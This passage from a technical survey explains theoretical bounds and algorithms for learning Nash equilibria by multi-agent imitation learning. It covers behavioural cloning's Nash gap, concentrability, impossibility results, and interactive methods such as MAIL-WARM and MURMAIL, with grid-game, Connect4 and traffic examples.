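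The outlook improves if each expert has a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is best whatever the other agents do. A driver who should stop at a red light regardless of the other cars has one, but a driver choosing a side of the narrow road does not. With dominant strategies, the best deviation from the learned policies is simply the expert's own policy. The Nash gap then measures only what an agent loses by copying its expert imperfectly, and for n agents

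Nash gap ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)²

The cloning error ε is the sum of the absolute differences between an expert's and a learner's action probabilities, averaged over the states the experts visit, for the agent with the largest average. With two agents, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the gap is 4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 400, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 200.

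Between dominant strategies and the worst case, Bergerault and colleagues use a function δ(ε), the most that an agent's best response can change when its partners' policies are wrong by ε. The bound becomes

Nash gap ≤ (2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)²

In the narrow road example, δ depends on which equilibrium the experts play. If both keep left, left remains the best response until the partner errs in two thirds of meetings, so δ is zero for small errors. If the experts play the mixed equilibrium, each keeps left a third of the time, and if one keeps left even slightly more often, the other's best response is to always keep left. The bound then stays large however small the error is, although the true Nash gap shrinks to zero with the error. The bound is therefore least useful for games where good play has to be unpredictable.

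Adding an entropy bonus to the experts' objective, which rewards random play, may help. In a simulated game of tag on a six-square grid, Bergerault and colleagues found that a larger bonus made best responses less sensitive to errors. They caution that this does not necessarily reduce the Nash gap.

### How many demonstrations does cloning need?

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, gave the first bound on the amount of expert data needed to learn a Nash equilibrium in a Markov game. It covers two-player zero-sum games, and its version of the Nash gap adds the two players' possible gains together. With N demonstrations, S states and at most A actions per player, behavioural cloning satisfies, with 95 per cent probability,

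Nash gap ≤ C × (8/(1 − γ)²) × √(S × A × log²(40S) / N)

C is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how far a player trying to exploit the learned policies would stray from the demonstrations. Let d(π₁, π₂)(s) be how often play reaches state s under a pair of policies, with later steps discounted. Let b₁ be a best response to learner 2 and b₂ a best response to learner 1. Then

C = the largest value of d(b₁, E₂)(s) / d(E₁, E₂)(s) + the largest value of d(E₁, b₂)(s) / d(E₁, E₂)(s)

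Each maximum is over all states and all best responses. If the exploiting player reaches some state 10 per cent of the time and the experts reach it 0.1 per cent of the time, the ratio is 100. If the experts never reach it, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

For a fixed Nash gap, N has to grow in proportion to C². (The paper's summary of its results lists C instead of C², but the theorem implies the square.) The constants are far too large for planning a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for showing what makes a game hard. For a game with 72 states, four actions per player and a discount factor of 0.9, guaranteeing a Nash gap of 1 would take about 47 billion demonstrations, even with C at its minimum of 2.

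### Why a simulator does not solve the problem

Freihaut and colleagues also prove that for any method that learns from a fixed set of expert recordings, there is a zero-sum game in which its expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. This holds even if the method has unlimited recordings and an exact model of how every action changes the state.

In Tang and colleagues' game, a learner that knew the dynamics could have steered from an unfamiliar state back to the experts' path. The new construction removes that option. At the crucial state, each combination of actions leads to a different state, so knowing the dynamics doesn't help the learner infer which combination the experts would have chosen.

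In the theorem, "non-interactive" means that a method cannot ask an expert what to do in a new state. MAGAIL, MA-AIRL, MIFQ and MAMQL all practise in a simulator, but they are non-interactive in this sense, so the limit applies to them as much as to BC. Inferring the rewards doesn't avoid the limit either, since the recordings may not determine the rewards in states the experts never visited.

Tang and colleagues' bounds point the same way. For the value gap, joint cloning has the same quadratic guarantee as with one agent, εT², where ε is the training error. Inverse reinforcement learning over joint actions, which practises in an environment, improves this to εT. For the regret gap, both guarantees have the same form,

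εuT/β

where β is the smallest share of time that the experts spend in any state, and u is the most that a single step can cost the expert after a deviation. Tang and colleagues construct games in which each method does this badly, so the extra practice does not improve the worst case.

### An opponent who behaves irrationally

The theorem left open whether demonstrations might be enough when they cover every state that a best response to the experts could reach. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) used a three-state game to show that they are not. Player 2 chooses between a safe state, where nobody earns anything, and a contest that player 1 wins on average by mixing its actions correctly. Entering the contest against an expert is a mistake, so the demonstrations never include the contest.

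Suppose that in the contest player 1 receives 3 from player 2 if they choose the same side of a coin and pays 1 to player 2 if they choose different sides. An expert playing as player 1 who picks each side half the time earns 1 on average, whatever player 2 does. A learner who always picks heads loses 1 whenever player 2 picks tails. It would be irrational for player 2 to enter the contest against the expert, but profitable against the learner.

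With these payoffs, a learner could protect itself by tossing a coin in any unfamiliar state. The proof rules out such default choices by using two slightly different contests that require different mixed strategies but that the learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations alone. For some game, the expected Nash gap is then at least (T − 1)/60, however many demonstrations there are. This lower bound is 1.65 for T = 100, which is much weaker than the bound from the earlier construction, but it still grows with the length of the game.

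The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on C_max, the largest concentrability over all the policies a learner might end up with. Leaving aside the size of the game, any non-interactive method needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations to reach a Nash gap of ε in the worst case, and BC needs on the order of C_max²/ε². BC's dependence on ε is already the best possible, so a discriminator cannot improve it in the worst case, though it may still improve the value gap or work better in a particular game.

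The experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived games. Two players raced to a goal on a three-by-three grid, and the first to arrive took a reward of 1 from the other. BC's Nash gap stayed roughly constant as the number of demonstrations grew. Demonstrations from a mixture of several equilibria covered more states and lowered the gap, but adding more of them did not lower it further. The experiments did not test MAGAIL or MA-AIRL.

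### Reweighting recordings and asking experts

The remedies either assume that the recordings cover every state or query the experts again. MALICE, proposed by Tang and colleagues, assumes full coverage. In each round, it computes how often each possible deviation by one agent would reach each state and divides this by how often the experts reach it. It then weights the cloning error by this ratio and trains against the worst deviation.

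MALICE improves the guarantee from εuT/β to εuT. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.001, u = 5, T = 100 and β = 0.001, the bound falls from 500 to 0.5. But part of the improvement comes from a stricter definition of ε. In MALICE's bound, ε is the error after reweighting, which is harder to make small when the weights are large and there are few relevant recordings.

BLADES, also by Tang and colleagues, extends DAgger by running the learners under every possible deviation before querying the expert, so the original recordings don't have to cover the states the learners reach. Both algorithms have to go through all the deviations, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states. With 72 states and four actions, one player has 4⁷² deterministic policies, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Tang and colleagues present the algorithms as idealised and leave practical versions to later work.

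*Learning Equilibria from Data* offers two ways to avoid that search. One, MAIL-BRO, relies on an oracle that supplies a best response to each learner. It plays the best response against the learner, asks the expert what to do in a state they reach, and shifts the learner's policy towards the answer. This focuses the queries on states that an exploiter would lead the learner into. But computing a best response normally requires the rewards, and imitation learning is meant to work without them.

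MURMAIL needs no such oracle. It trains an opponent to steer the game towards states where the learner and the expert disagree most, whether or not those states are profitable. The disagreement in a state is

the sum over a of (E(a|s) − π(a|s))² = the sum over a of [E(a|s)² − 2E(a|s)π(a|s) + π(a|s)²]

The algorithm has no access to the expert's probabilities, but it can query the expert twice in the same state to get two independent actions. The probability that they match is the sum of E(a|s)² over all actions a, and the other terms are just as easy to estimate. This approach requires a very large number of queries.

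MAIL-WARM, from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, reduces that number by separating exploration from imitation. It fixes one player to the expert's policy and trains the other to reach each state at each step of the game, recording the expert's actions along the way. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed and clones the expert's actions from the new recordings. On the race grid, its Nash gap fell with far fewer expert queries than MURMAIL's.

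The last column of the table shows how the guaranteed data requirement grows when the target Nash gap is halved.

| Method | Access to the expert | Main condition or cost | Growth in expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Recordings | Finite C_max | 4 times |
| MALICE | Recordings | Experts visit every state; exponential computation | Not analysed |
| BLADES | Queries | Exponential computation | Not analysed |
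| MAIL-BRO | Queries | Best-response oracle | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Queries | Small numbers of states and actions | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Queries | Small numbers of states and actions | 4 times |

Unlike a game engine or a planning program, human drivers cannot easily answer millions of queries. MAIL-WARM would also require them to drive among cars controlled to create unusual situations.

### Learning from similar states

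The impossibility proofs treat an unfamiliar state as entirely new, but a neural network may generalise to it from similar states in its training data. Viano and colleagues formalise this for games with linear rewards and transitions. They replace C_max with a coefficient that measures how well the demonstrations cover the directions in feature space that a deviation would explore. An unvisited state causes no difficulty if its features resemble those of visited ones. The new coefficient is never larger than C_max and can be finite when C_max is infinite.

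BC failed on the race grid with 288 features that treated every state and action separately, and with 80 features that described the players' relative positions. Its Nash gap fell to zero with 262 features from a linear neural network. Recordings can therefore be enough even when they omit some states, but success depends on the features. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that good features are difficult to find and depend on the game.

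The interactive algorithm needs no coverage condition. It sends an explorer towards poorly covered features and records the expert's responses. Its theoretical bound grows with the fourth power of the number of features, so reducing the features from 288 to 80 cuts the bound by a factor of about 170. Learning was also faster in practice with the smaller set.

Their neural-network version's results in Connect4 show how much queries can matter. The expert was an optimal solver, and the first player can force a win, so a learner that fully matched the expert would win every game as first player. Against an opponent trained to exploit it, the interactive learner won 21 per cent of games as first player and BC won none. Against the weakest opponent tested, the interactive learner won 97 per cent and BC won 54 per cent.

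### When nobody is trying to exploit the learners

These limits matter most when agents will look for profitable deviations, as in competitive games, markets or negotiations. Tang and colleagues note that the value gap can be a reasonable objective if the agents follow the learned policy. A traffic simulation in which the same network drives every car is close to this case, since no car is trying to exploit the others. Even without such deviations, imitation errors can still take the traffic into unfamiliar states through ordinary covariate shift.

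A self-driving car's policy was not part of the demonstrations, so adding the car to the simulation may lead to states where the simulated drivers respond unrealistically. A fixed policy may reach these states by chance, while a policy trained in the simulator may learn to exploit them. For example, if the simulated drivers always brake for a car that pushes in, the policy may learn to push in, and then encounter human drivers who close the gap.
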